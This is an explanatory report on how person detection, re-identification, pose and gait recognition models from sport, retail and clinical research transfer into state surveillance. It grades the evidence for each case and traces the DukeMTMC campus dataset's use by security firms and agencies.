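# How vision models built for sport, retail and health become tools of state surveillance

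## What do these models do, and what counts as a move into state surveillance?

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images and video. Much of it deals with people, including where they are in the frame, how they stand and move, and whether a man at a door is the same man who crossed a car park ten minutes earlier. Sports clubs, physiotherapists, retailers and police forces all use this kind of software. The industry calls much of it video analytics, a term for software that detects, counts, tracks or searches for people and objects in camera footage.

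Civil and police vision systems use much of the same technology, since software that can track a player across a pitch can in principle track a protester across a square. But this overlap does not prove that the police version came from the civil one. Some tools did pass from shops to police, some had security funding from the start, and in other cases both sides drew on the same academic research. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the software does at each step and having a rule for what counts as a move into state surveillance.

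### From a camera frame to a search result

Suppose a woman in a green coat walks through a shopping centre with four cameras. A system that follows her works in roughly five steps, though many systems skip the third.

The first step is detection, in which a model processes each frame and draws a box around everything it classes as a person, with a confidence score. The designer sets the minimum score. A lower minimum misses fewer people but also boxes more things that are not people. Brkljač and Brkljač (2025), in *Person detection and re-identification in open-world settings of retail stores*, tried a low-cost system in a shop and found that certain arrangements of objects set off false detections. The software then matched the non-existent person correctly from frame to frame.

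Tracking links the boxes from successive frames into a timed path for each person. Position is often enough to tell which box belongs to which path, but when two people cross, trackers rely on appearance. *From Broadcast to Minimap* (2025), a paper on football video, reports that the dominant method in sports analytics pairs a detector with a tracker and adds ready-made features from person re-identification (re-ID), the task of finding the same person in images from other cameras or times.

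Pose estimation locates a person's joints and produces a stick figure or a 3D body model. *PoseForge* (2026), a tool for coaches in sports such as cricket, reconstructs a 3D pose from a single camera. It measures the gap between the feet, the elbow angle and the lean of the body, and grades each against a threshold to comment on technique and injury risk. Physiotherapy apps also need joint positions. *Physics Informed Human Posture Estimation Based on 3D Landmarks from Monocular RGB-Videos* (Leuthold, Xiloyannis and Zimmermann, 2025) refines the output of BlazePose, an existing real-time pose model, by penalising results in which a patient's bones differ from their expected length. This cut the error in 3D joint position by 10.2% and the error in the angles between body segments by 16.6%. The software is meant to run on ordinary laptops and phones.

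A model then turns the cropped image of the person into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that similar things get similar lists. *Emergent AI Surveillance* (Nguyen, Stoykova and Arazo, 2025) tests models that produce 512 numbers per image. No single number stands for "green coat". Nguyen and colleagues point out that it is often unclear whether a match rested on the body, the clothes or the bag.

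The last step is search. The system stores the embeddings in an index, takes a new image as the query, and ranks the stored images by how close their embeddings are to the query's. Re-ID researchers call the query the probe and the stored images the gallery. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of searches whose top result is the right person, and it can vary a lot within one site. *DukeMTMC4ReID* (Gou, Karanam and colleagues) tested mid-2010s methods on footage from eight campus cameras, and the best combination scored from 30.4% to 70.8% depending on which camera supplied the probe. Models have improved greatly since then, and *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025) describes the standard benchmarks as almost saturated. Poor viewpoints and distant, blurry figures remain a problem for real cameras.

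| Step | Output | Coach | Shop | Clinic | Police force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A box around each person | Who is on the pitch | Visitor counts, queue length | Separates the patient from the room | Skips hours of empty footage |
| Tracking | A timed path | Distance run, team shape | Route through the aisles, time at a display | Walking speed | Which way a suspect left |
| Pose estimation | Joint positions | Elbow angle, body lean | Reaching for goods or putting them back | Joint angles, progress in therapy | Falls, fights, running |
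| Embedding | A list of numbers per image | Keeps players apart after they collide | Recognises a shopper at the next camera | Very little | Recognises a stranger at the next camera |
| Search | A ranked list of images | Every clip of one player | Repeat visits | Very little | Every sighting of one person across many cameras |

Two cells in the clinic's column are nearly empty because a clinic knows who its patient is and has no reason to pick them out of a crowd. Its software can stop after the third step, and anyone who wants to use it for surveillance has to add the identifying part. Some sports systems already include it. *SoccerTrack v2* (2025) describes a reference system for football that chains a person detector, a pose estimator, a re-ID model and a tracker, then uses the pose to crop the player's torso so another model can read the shirt number. One entry in the *SoccerNet 2025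 Challenges Results* (2025), a report on an annual football-video competition, also uses re-ID similarity to join broken tracks of the same player. These systems contain nearly everything a police search needs, although they only have to distinguish a few dozen people on a pitch, each wearing a number.

Police are interested in what people do as well as where they are. *Multi Camera Connected Vision System with Multi View Analytics* (Munsif, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) surveys a decade of work on combining tracking, re-ID and action recognition across cameras. It lists smart surveillance among the main applications, alongside autonomous vehicles and robots that work with people. The Marshall Project (2025), a newsroom that covers criminal justice, reported that police in New York City were exploring alerts for people who behave erratically. Such alerts need some measure of movement, though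 not necessarily a stick figure.

### Measuring a walk and recognising a walker

Gait analysis measures how someone walks, usually for medicine or sport, without identifying them. Gait recognition identifies people by their walk and body shape.

*Designing Computerized Gait Analysis for Pediatric Care* (2026) describes clinical gait analysis through the views of clinicians who treat children. They choose a set of sensors for each analysis and use the measurements in diagnosis, treatment planning and rehabilitation. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a paper on gait recognition, explains how this clinical work relates to identifying people. Researchers measured gait with wearable sensors, which became important for diagnosing disease, and related work suggested that a person's walk is distinctive like a fingerprint, which made it a candidate for identifying people at a distance. *OptiGait-LGBM* (2025)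 proposes a way to re-identify people by their gait for wide-area surveillance, and its introduction also covers diagnosis and the rehabilitation of patients with mobility problems. This shows that the two uses are close in the literature, but the paper does not show a clinical system becoming a police one.

Gait recognition, unlike gait analysis, needs a gallery of earlier walks to compare with. *GaitFace* (2026), a dataset for identifying people at long range, uses cameras on the ground and third floors of a building, and its gallery holds one normal walking sequence per person. Its test treats ordinary surveillance footage as the enrolled sample, because nobody can collect careful gait samples at a distance. Under this design, a person can be added to the gallery by walking past a camera, without deliberately providing a sample.

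### Following someone whose name is unknown

Face recognition compares a face with a database of face images, each typically labelled with a name. Re-ID checks only whether two pictures show the same person. It can use a visible face but doesn't need one; Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which hiding faces gave minimal protection against re-ID.

The shop system of Brkljač and Brkljač makes the mechanism plain. When a person appears, the software compares their embedding with the entries in its gallery. If one is close enough, the person gets that entry's identity. If none is, the software creates a new entry. So the woman in the green coat becomes, say, number 17 at the entrance and is still number 17 at the shoe display, and the shop can add up how long she spent there without ever learning what she is called. (It does not always work. People who turned round, or left the scene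 and came back, often became two or three different numbers.)

Records from outside the system can later supply a tracked person's name. If the person tracked as number 17 pays by card at 14:10, or gets into a car with a readable number plate, that record links a name to their whole path, including the parts before it. The assurance that "we do not know who these people are" is therefore weaker than it sounds. Police can also start with a known suspect's photograph and find every place the suspect appears.

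How long re-ID can track a person depends mostly on clothes. Short-term re-ID assumes that people keep the same outfit between cameras, which is reasonable for one visit to a shop or an airport. Long-term re-ID has to cope with changes of clothing and is much harder. Build, hair and clothing are often called soft biometrics, traits that narrow down who someone is but do not identify them on their own. The distinction between short and long term can blur, however. Nathan Wessler, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), pointed out in MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition* (2025) that someone who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter presents the same profile every day.

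Police can now search with a typed description instead of a picture, using tools such as those from Flock, an American company best known for cameras that read number plates. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* quotes searches such as "person on skateboard" and "person wearing orange vest and construction hat". TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*, summarising an investigation by *Wired*, describes a watch list that monitors part of a city until someone who fits a description appears. Neither function requires a name or a particular suspect, and a description such as "person wearing scrubs" could fit many people.

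### What counts as state surveillance, and how a tool gets there

From here on, state surveillance means the use of these tools by police, border, intelligence or prison bodies, or by a firm acting for them, to watch, find or identify people. A public hospital that measures a child's gait falls outside this definition, even though it is a state body. A shop whose guards use re-ID to spot a returning thief also falls outside it, but the definition applies once the shop passes the footage to the police and they run a search on it.

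This report defines a move into state surveillance by who uses the tool and for what. Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022) instead sorted research by task in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They counted six tasks as visual surveillance, including face recognition, re-ID, action recognition and crowd counting, while accepting that these tasks also have benign commercial uses. Sorting by task works for counting papers, but it would class a football re-ID paper as surveillance and it leaves out pose estimation, so it cannot be used to tell whether a particular tool has moved into state surveillance.

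Capabilities move by four transfer routes, and one case may involve several.

- By model or code: Nguyen and colleagues trained search models on video objects with every person removed, and the models could still match people. This was a laboratory result, so it shows that the route is open and not that a police force has taken it.
- By dataset: Gou and colleagues re-cut DukeMTMC, campus footage released for research on tracking, into a re-ID benchmark, with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security.
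- By company or product: Veritone, a video analytics firm with mostly media and entertainment clients, sells police a tool called Track that finds people by build, hair, clothing and accessories.
- By access to footage: police who use Track can add video that members of the public upload from doorbell cameras and phones.

DukeMTMC is a poor example of a harmless project turned to surveillance, because its footage was meant from the start for tracking people across fixed cameras, which Gou and colleagues call surveillance cameras. The footage route needs no change to the software. According to the ACLU of Maine, Flock sells its cameras to private customers as well as police, and adds the number-plate readings to a database that police search nationwide.

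### Grading the evidence

The evidence for claims that civil research "feeds" surveillance ranges from a sentence in a paper's introduction to a police search log. These claims fall into four grades, from weakest to strongest.

1. A paper names surveillance as a use.
2. A security firm uses the data or code.
3. A state body buys the product.
4. A state body is shown using it.

Grade 1 is easy to meet, because authors have good reason to list important applications whether or not anyone builds them. Gou and colleagues, for example, open by calling re-ID "a critical component of modern surveillance systems". Grade 2 needs something like a company's own paper that reports training on a dataset, or a licence notice inside its product. Even a company's paper may describe an experiment that never reached a customer.

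Track is at grade 3 because it has reported customers, but no particular search is on the public record. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that 400 customers used it, including state and local police departments and universities, and that federal prosecutors had begun using it for criminal investigations the previous August. The public sector was only 6% of Veritone's business, but the company called it its fastest-growing market. Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, said several ongoing cases included video evidence from Track, but could not name them. Flock's people search is at grade 4 because 404 Media reviewed data showing that police had run such searches at least hundreds of times, sometimes specifying race.

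The grades measure how a model is used, not where it came from. A log of officers' Flock searches cannot show whether the underlying model was first built for retail, sport or security, so a case counts as a transfer only if there is evidence of both its origin and its use by the state. Secrecy also distorts the grades. Reporters can request contracts and logs from city police, but intelligence agencies leave very few such records, so a low grade for an intelligence use may reflect what outsiders can see more than what the agency does.

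## How can a model trained for one task do another?

Models and code can transfer between tasks because little of what a vision model learns is specific to its task. A network trained to tell parked cars apart learns to use colour, texture, outline and the arrangement of parts, and the same cues tell pedestrians apart. How well the skill carries over has to be tested, and it depends a good deal on whether the software must find a pedestrian again in the same clip or on a different camera.

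### What training rewards

Training an embedding model usually starts with images grouped by the object they show, such as twelve views of one car and nine of another, for thousands of objects. Training adjusts the model so that embeddings from the same group become more alike and embeddings from different groups less alike. The only signal is whether two images show the same object, and the training data doesn't specify what a car is or which features matter.

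"Alike" here usually means cosine similarity. Treat each embedding as an arrow and take the cosine of the angle between two arrows: 1 means they point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Nguyen and colleagues, whose search models featured in the previous section, train with a formula called the multi-similarity loss. (A loss measures how badly a model is doing, and training tries to shrink it.) For one image $i$ the loss is

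$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\in P_i}e^{-\alpha(s_{ij}-b)}\Big)+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\in N_i}e^{\beta(s_{ij}-b)}\Big)$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between images $i$ and $j$. The set $P_i$ holds images of the same object that the model finds hard to match, and $N_i$ holds images of other objects that it tends to confuse with this one. The settings $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $b$ control how hard the formula pulls and pushes.

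With the illustrative values $b=0.5$, $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=10$, two images of the same car add 0.19 to the loss if their similarity is 0.9 and 0.59 if it is 0.1. Images of two different cars add 0.40 at a similarity of 0.9 and almost nothing at 0.1. Training lowers the loss, so it makes images of the same car more similar and images of different cars less similar.

Suppose the model is given two pictures of a car, one from the front in sunlight and one from the side in shade. The loss penalises any number in the list that tracks brightness or camera angle, because it differs between the pictures, and rewards any that tracks the two-tone paint or the proportions of the body, because it stays the same. The pattern on a shirt and the build of the person wearing it also stay the same when the light and camera angle change. The model can process pictures of people too, because it produces a list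 of numbers for any image and has no fixed set of categories.

### A search worked by hand

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show how a search works. The query is a picture of the woman in the green coat, with the embedding (0.8, 0.6). The gallery holds four pictures, two of her and two of strangers. Each embedding here is a vector of length 1, so the cosine similarity of two embeddings is found by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results. The first gallery picture has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), so its similarity to the query is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96.

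| Rank | Gallery embedding | Who it shows | Similarity to query | Correct so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | The woman | 0.96 | 1 of 1 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | A stranger | 0.80 | 1 of 2 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | The woman | 0.60 | 2 of 3 |
| 4 | (−0.6, 0.8) | A stranger | 0 | 2 of 4 |

Average precision takes the "correct so far" fraction at each rank where a correct picture appears, and averages those fractions. Here that is (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precision scores for all queries, multiplied by 100, so this search would contribute 83. The same search gets a perfect score on rank-1 accuracy. If the first stranger had scored 0.97 instead of 0.80, the average precision would drop to 0.58 and the rank-1 score to zero.

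Neither score measures what happens when the person is not in the gallery. If the two pictures of the woman are removed, the search still returns a list, with a stranger at the top on 0.80. An operator who wants an alert instead of a list has to set a minimum similarity. At 0.5 the system flags both pictures of the woman and one stranger. At 0.9 it drops the stranger, but also one of the pictures of her. No threshold in this gallery flags both pictures of her without also flagging a stranger.

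### Finding people without having trained on them

Police have ordinary reasons to want software that finds objects. Europol, the EU's police agency, detects objects in the backgrounds of child abuse images and asks the public where they come from. A detective may want to find every appearance of a particular car. Nguyen and colleagues asked whether a model built to find objects would also find people if its training data contained no people.

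The researchers used YouTube-VIS, a collection of video clips in which each object is outlined and labeled. It contains 8,430 objects in 40 categories, including about 2,000 people. They made two training sets from it, each with about 93,000 images of some 3,300 objects. One set included 1,792 people, and they removed every person from the other. They gave the models ready-made outlines, so the experiment tested only the embedding step. Then they searched for each person in the test clips.

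The main model was CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on images paired with text. The table gives its mean average precision (mAP) for person searches on the YouTube-VIS test clips and on two low-resolution re-identification benchmarks.

| Version of CLIP | People in the training set | YouTube-VIS | CUHK03 | Market-1501 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, then trained further | Yes | 88.7 | 34.7 | 26.3 |
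| Pretrained, then trained further | No | 86.8 | 33.8 | 23.5 |
| Trained from scratch | Yes | 79.7 | 20.1 | 18.4 |
| Trained from scratch | No | 78.4 | 19.6 | 17.7 |
| Pretrained only | Not applicable | 68.3 | 22.9 | 14.7 |

Taking the people out lowered the pretrained model's score by 1.9 points on YouTube-VIS and 2.8 on Market-1501. Three other network designs also scored lower on YouTube-VIS without people, between 80.0 and 87.2, compared with between 82.6 and 89.7 with them.

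The 86.8 score is weaker evidence than it appears that a model can learn person search from objects alone, because CLIP had almost certainly been trained on many images of people before the experiment began. The from-scratch run is better evidence. The same network started with no prior training, was trained only on the set without people, and scored 78.4, just 1.3 points below its counterpart.

It is weaker evidence that the result would help a police force find someone across a city. In YouTube-VIS an object keeps its identity only within one clip, so a correct match shows the same clothes a short time later. Market-1501 uses pictures from separate cameras, and there the from-scratch model scored 17.7. A random ordering would score below 1, so the model has learned something, but purpose-built re-ID models do far better, and a force that set out to track people would buy one of those. The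 finding matters more to a force or shop that has bought object search and believes it cannot be used on people.

In the last row of the table, further training on animals, vehicles and other things, with no people among them, raised CLIP's person search score on YouTube-VIS from 68.3 to 86.8. Clothing is probably part of the explanation, since a model that is good at matching objects will also match coats. When Nguyen and colleagues restricted both queries and gallery to upper clothing, the model still scored 25.6 on CUHK03, against 33.8 for whole people.

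They call this overlearning, a term from earlier work by Song and Shmatikov for abilities that a network acquires beyond its training goal. Song and Shmatikov had found such abilities hard to censor without damaging the model. Nguyen and colleagues tried two safeguards:

- *Index exclusion* puts a detector in front of the search index, and the system discards the embedding of anything the detector labels a person. Person search on YouTube-VIS fell from 86.8 to 4.4 and object search only from 89.9 to 89.0.
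- *Confusion loss* reverses the pull for people, so that training pushes images of the same person apart. Person search fell to 10.6 and object search to 82.8.

With both in place, accuracy fell to 1.7 for person search and 82.0 for object search. Object search, the task the customer is paying for, therefore lost about eight points, and it lost twelve on OVIS, a harder dataset in which objects are often partly hidden.

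Index exclusion is easy to implement, but it misses anyone the detector fails to recognise as a person, and detectors in related tasks make more mistakes with some demographic groups than with others. It also leaves the embedding model unchanged, so whoever runs the index could switch the filter off. Confusion loss changes the model itself and is harder to remove, but it requires pictures of people for training. A developer who had kept people out of the data for privacy would have to add them back. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the protection could be partly defeated. A vendor has little commercial reason to give up eight points on its main product for this unless a customer or a law requires it.

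### From body measurements to identity

Object search becomes person search with no extra work, but pose estimation needs another stage to identify someone from a stick figure. *Gait Recognition in the Wild with Dense 3D Representations and A Benchmark* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes such a stage, called SMPLGait. It starts from SMPL, a body model from computer graphics that describes a person in each video frame with 85 numbers: 72 for pose, 10 for body shape and 3 for position relative to the camera. Existing software estimates all of them from ordinary video.

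SMPLGait has two branches. One takes the person's silhouette in each frame and computes a grid of features, $F$. The other passes the 85 body numbers through a small network to get a second grid, $G$. The system then combines them as

$$\hat F = F(I+G)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves $F$ unchanged when $G$ is zero. The body model therefore supplies a correction. The same woman gives a very different silhouette to a camera overhead than to one at eye level, and $G$ shifts the features to make up for the difference. The system pools the corrected features from all frames into one embedding per walk and compares walks by cosine similarity, as in the worked search.

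Zheng and colleagues tested this on Gait3D, a dataset they built from supermarket camera footage, with 1,000 queries against a gallery of 5,369 walking sequences. Rank-1 accuracy was 47.7% with silhouettes alone and 53.2% with the 3D body estimates added. Two methods that used only joint positions scored 0.24% and 6.25%. Zheng and colleagues say these scores were low because a few joints show little about body shape and because shoppers stop, turn and change speed.

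In 2022, pose helped a gait recogniser a little but was nearly useless by itself in uncontrolled footage. Even that small benefit is in some doubt. *MHRGait* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team behind OpenGait, a widely used gait recognition toolkit, found no consistent benefit from the 3D cue once the silhouette model was good enough.

Their own results make pose look much more revealing. Duan and colleagues use two existing models unmodified, the SAM 3 video tracker and a body estimator called SAM 3D Body. For each frame, the estimator gives 184 numbers for the pose of the body and hands. A small network with 2.76 million parameters then learns to recognise people from those numbers alone, without silhouette, clothing or face. Its rank-1 accuracy was 67.8% on SUSTech1K, which includes walkers with bags, umbrellas and changed clothes, against 55.5% for the previous best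 pose-based method. On CCPG, which focuses on changes of clothing, it averaged 68.2% against 60.4%. The hands mattered more than one might expect, since the body numbers alone gave only 59.8% on SUSTech1K.

Combining the pose numbers with silhouettes raised rank-1 accuracy on SUSTech1K from 82.3% to 90.6%, and on the night-time footage from 28.8% to 57.2%.

The pose-only network is weak on new footage. When Duan and colleagues trained it on CCPG and tested it on SUSTech1K, its accuracy fell to 13.7%. On CCGR-MINI, a difficult benchmark that mixes viewpoints, ground surfaces and walking speeds, it reached only 10.9% even when trained on the same collection. An agency could not expect this network to identify people on a street.

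Still, the gap between gait analysis and gait recognition has narrowed since 2022. *DPAGait* (2026) describes stride frequency and the size of limb movements as traits that often survive changes of clothing and viewpoint, which makes them useful for identification. *Attribute-Centric Vision-Language Alignment for Fine-Grained Gait Understanding* (2026) labels walks by attributes such as how widely the arms swing. A physiotherapist might record the same things about a patient. A clinic that deletes its video and keeps only the joint positions still protects its patients' faces, but it can no longer safely assume that a moving stick figure identifies nobody.

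### Starting from a general-purpose model

Most recent work starts with a model that someone else trained on a broad collection of images. Three common choices are CLIP, trained on images and their accompanying text; Meta's DINOv2, trained on 142 million unlabeled images; and Meta's SAM, trained to outline whatever a user points to. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) uses features from such models for biometric tasks without retraining the models.

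Before 2024 a gait recogniser usually needed a separate model to extract silhouettes or joints, and somebody had to label large numbers of images by hand to train it. Ye, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *BigGait*, replaced that model with DINOv2 and left its weights frozen. Three small add-ons turn its general features into something like a gait signal:

- the first separates the person from the background;
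- the second keeps the features that describe the body;
- the third smooths away fine texture such as logos, because a recogniser left to itself will latch on to clothes.

The whole system, including the general-purpose model, needs 12.7 billion operations per frame, compared with 45.4 billion for a typical silhouette system.

*BiggerGait* (Ye, Fan and colleagues, 2025), the follow-up, removes much of that gait-specific design. It tested SAM, CLIP and DINOv2, and each supported gait recognition. With DINOv2, rank-1 accuracy on CCPG was 89.8% for people who had changed their whole outfit, against 78.6% for the best silhouette-only method in the comparison. A vision model processes an image in successive layers, and the middle layers worked better for this task than the last one. In the small version of DINOv2, layer 6 averaged 89.5% and the final layer 80.9%. Combining all the layers did better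 still. Features useful for identifying people by their walk were present throughout a model that had not been trained for that task.

Training BiggerGait on CCPG took about 8.8 hours on eight graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each, which a university department or a small security company can afford. Either would also need labelled footage of people walking, and the results depend heavily on which footage they use. When trained on CCGR-MINI and tested on CCPG, the DINOv2 version got only 23.2% of searches right when people had changed their whole outfit. Ye and colleagues think this is probably because few people in the training footage change clothes, and those who do change only their tops.

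Re-ID researchers have done the same. *Attribute-Centric Vision-Language Alignment* describes CLIP-ReID as a method that adapts a vision-language model to re-ID without anyone writing descriptions of the people. *DINOv2 Driven Gait Representation Learning for Video-Based Visible-Infrared Person Re-identification* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses DINOv2 to match people between ordinary and infrared cameras, where clothing colour is no help. *Vocabulary-Guided Gait Recognition* (2026) guides a gait recogniser with the text encoder of either a vision-language model or a text-only language model.

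IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, runs a programme called BRIAR to identify people from up to a kilometre away or from drones. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) describes FarSight, a system that four American universities built for BRIAR. FarSight's gait module is BigGait, which runs on DINOv2, and two of the researchers who developed BigGait also worked on FarSight. Its body-shape module learns from CLIP, which labels each body with opposed phrases such as "muscular" and "slender".

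FarSight's gait module put the right person among its top 20 results in 93.2% of searches, up from 49.5% for the previous version. Liu and colleagues credit the change to BigGait. But each gallery held fewer than 900 people, so a list of 20 is a fairly coarse filter. The harder test includes searches for people who are not in the gallery. With the threshold set so that only 1% of those searches raise a false alarm, the gait module missed 75.9% of the people who were in the gallery. Combining face, body and gait lowered the miss rate to 44.9%.

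FarSight is one of the clearest public examples of transfer by model. Meta and OpenAI released DINOv2 and CLIP for general use, and the FarSight paper names both as components. The paper does not show any agency using FarSight on real targets, so the case is grade 2 on the report's scale, although it involves a security-funded team rather than a security firm.

### Searching footage with a typed description

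CLIP's training also explains how a typed description can replace a query picture. CLIP has one part for images and one for text, and both produce embeddings in the same space. Training moves an image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. The embedding of a typed description is therefore close to those of the images it fits, and the search runs exactly as before. If the words "woman in a green coat" produced (0.8, 0.6), the search would return the gallery in the worked example in the same order.

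Newer systems also let the user ask questions or set standing instructions. *Vocabulary-Guided Gait Recognition* describes the design of one of them, LLaVA, which connects a CLIP-style image encoder to a language model through a small adapter. According to Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, older video analytics could detect only objects their makers had laboriously trained them to recognize. A vision-language model can also draw on what it has learned from text. It might find a zebra without ever having seen a picture of one, because the text it learned from describes a zebra as looking like a striped horse. The operator doesn't need a menu or training in the software.

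It is also cheap. Stanley puts the cost of having Google's Gemini model analyse streamed video at roughly ten cents an hour. At that price, watching one camera around the clock costs $2.40 a day. A guard would cost that much in a few minutes.

The evidence on errors is thin. IPVM, a firm that tests surveillance equipment, tried one security company's product and, in Stanley's account, got some results that were "incredibly impressive" and others that were "incredibly bad". He also cites academic and industry researchers who found that most such models have trouble with counting and spatial relations, sometimes ignore part of a request, and sometimes describe things that are not there. These findings don't provide an error rate, and the models have improved since. But the kinds of failure are informative because police descriptions tend to combine several details. If an officer searches for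 a man in a grey hoodie with a red bag and the system ignores the bag, it will return men in grey hoodies with or without one, and the officer may not notice.

Typed search also has the threshold problem, because a ranked search puts somebody first even if nobody in the footage fits the description. The wording of a request can be a problem too. Stanley gives "alert me if a Black man enters the neighborhood" as a request that such systems make easy, and another for anyone "behaving suspiciously". The first is objectionable because the software can act on it. The second has no settled visual meaning, but the software will still turn it into an embedding or an answer, and the person it picks out will look to the operator like any other match.

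## Which datasets moved into surveillance research?

Re-ID and gait recognition models learn from labelled footage of the same people seen several times. Real surveillance footage is hard to get and slow and expensive to label, so researchers have often filmed people in ordinary places or worked with someone who already had cameras there. Surveillance companies and military universities later used some of that footage in their own papers, and the best-documented case began on an American campus.

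### Filming students at Duke

One day in March 2014, eight fixed cameras at Duke University in North Carolina recorded people walking to and from class. The researchers filmed between lectures, when the paths are busiest. Each camera ran for 85 minutes at 60 frames a second, and together they recorded more than two million frames. Ristani, Solera and colleagues published the footage as DukeMTMC in *Performance Measures and a Data Set for Multi-Target, Multi-Camera Tracking* (2016). Five people spent a year marking points along each walker's path and linking the paths of the same walker on different cameras, and software filled in the frames between those points. Each walker had a number, so anyone who downloaded the dataset could look up where that person was, and on which camera, in any labelled frame.

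Ristani and colleagues list 2,834 people in the dataset, but the team released labels only for the first 50 minutes of each video, which cover about 1,850 people. Most accounts give the number as 2,000.

Ristani and colleagues already had security uses in mind in the first paper. Their opening example is an airport where guards follow a suspect from the lobby to the gate. They argue that guards would prefer the tracker that reports the suspect's position for longer, even if it makes more mistakes. They credit the National Science Foundation and the Army Research Office, which is part of the US Army Research Laboratory, for funding. The army grant's number suggests an award in 2016, two years after the filming, so the acknowledgement doesn't show that the army paid for the recording. But Harvey (2021), in *Duke MTMC Dataset*, writes that army money also supported the 2014 collection.

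Carlo Tomasi, the Duke professor who supervised the work, described how people were notified in a letter to the student newspaper, the Duke Chronicle's *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019). Posters at every entrance to the recording area explained the research and its goals, and gave an email address and phone number for anyone who wanted their data erased. Nobody asked for erasure. That is weak evidence of consent, since people hurrying to a lecture may not have read the posters, and no poster in 2014 could have listed the companies that would later use the footage.

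According to the Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces*, Duke's institutional review board, its ethics committee, had approved a study in a "defined indoor space", with data available to researchers elsewhere only on request. The team instead filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website. After press reports in 2019, including a Financial Times investigation, the board looked into the project, and the website came down on 25 April. Michael Schoenfeld, a Duke vice president, told the newspaper that the university had "no way of knowing" how people who accessed the data had used it. Copies stayed in circulation, and *Locality Aware Appearance Metric for Multi-Target Multi-Camera Tracking*, a paper from November 2019, still relied on them.

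Tomasi admitted both departures from the board's terms, said he had failed to consult it "at critical junctures", and apologised to everyone who had been recorded. He also wrote that he had never worked on facial recognition and had no interest in identifying people. The dataset labels people with numbers, not names, but his own team's example was a suspect whom airport guards could follow without knowing their name.

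### Who used the Duke footage

For a project called MegaPixels, researcher Adam Harvey and technologist Jules LaPlace traced the users of DukeMTMC. They searched for research papers that cited the dataset, checked that each had used it, and recorded where the authors worked. According to the Duke Chronicle, they verified 143 citations from China, 47.8% of the world total, and 57 from the United States. The table gives the users with the clearest ties to security work, as Harvey lists them.

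| Organisation | Year | What the work was about |
|---|---|---|
| Megvii | 2017–2018 | Tracking across cameras; re-ID |
| SenseNets and SenseTime (joint paper) | 2018 | Re-ID |
| Hikvision | 2018 | Re-ID |
| CloudWalk | 2018–2019 | Re-ID |
| National University of Defense Technology, China | 2018 | Detecting and tracking many objects in video |
| Army Engineering University, China | 2019 | Re-ID |
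| IARPA, with IBM | 2018 | Re-ID |
| US Department of Homeland Security | 2019 | Re-ID |
| Microsoft | 2018 | Running video analytics on many cameras |
| Vision Semantics, UK | 2018 | Re-ID without hand-labelled identities |

The first four rows are Chinese companies that sell face recognition or surveillance systems. In most of the American entries, an agency funded or supported the work rather than having its own staff do it. Harvey lists one re-ID paper twice, under CloudWalk and under IARPA and IBM, so a Chinese surveillance supplier and a US intelligence research agency were both connected to it. Harvey notes that Chinese companies technically had the same reasons for using the data as researchers in the United States and Europe.

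Megvii's *Multi-Target, Multi-Camera Tracking by Hierarchical Clustering* (2017) describes a system that detects people, computes re-ID features for each, joins neighbouring boxes into short tracks, merges those into longer tracks within each camera, and then merges tracks across cameras. Duke's hand-made labels were used to train and evaluate the system. The joint paper by SenseNets and SenseTime reports "extensive experiments" on the Duke data, and Harvey adds that such work has important applications in tracking suspects.

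In the month Duke took the website down, the New York Times named five companies that had supplied Chinese police with face recognition software used to track the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Four of them (Megvii, SenseTime, Hikvision and CloudWalk) are in the table. This is good evidence about the companies but much weaker evidence about the data, because the Duke papers were about re-ID and tracking, not face recognition, and no work from the papers in the table has been shown to have been used in a police product. Companies whose customers run city cameras may also have had better training footage than Duke's eight campus cameras provided. DukeMTMC was probably most useful to them as a benchmark for showing that their methods beat their rivals'. The evidence is grade 2. The involvement of the two military universities does not raise the grade, because publishing a tracking paper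 is not the same as tracking anyone.

### How tracking footage became a face dataset

Re-ID researchers work with cropped pictures of single people, so within a year of DukeMTMC's release two teams had cut its videos up.

Zheng, Zheng and Yang (2017), in *Unlabeled Samples Generated by GAN Improve the Person Re-identification Baseline in vitro*, made the DukeMTMC-reID dataset by taking one frame every two seconds from the DukeMTMC video and cropping each person along the hand-drawn boxes. It has 36,411 pictures of 1,812 people. They also trained an image generator on the pictures and added the generated pedestrians to the training set, which raised rank-1 accuracy on real pedestrians from 65.2% to 67.7%. Their funders included Google and the Data to Decisions Cooperative Research Centre, an Australian body that worked on data tools for defence and national security.

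Gou and colleagues made DukeMTMC4ReID, the version mentioned in the first section. They replaced the hand-drawn boxes with ones from an automatic detector, because a working surveillance system would have to use one too. Almost half of the dataset's 46,261 boxes show no person, and the team deliberately kept these to make the test realistic. The US Air Force's research office helped fund the work, along with the Department of Homeland Security.

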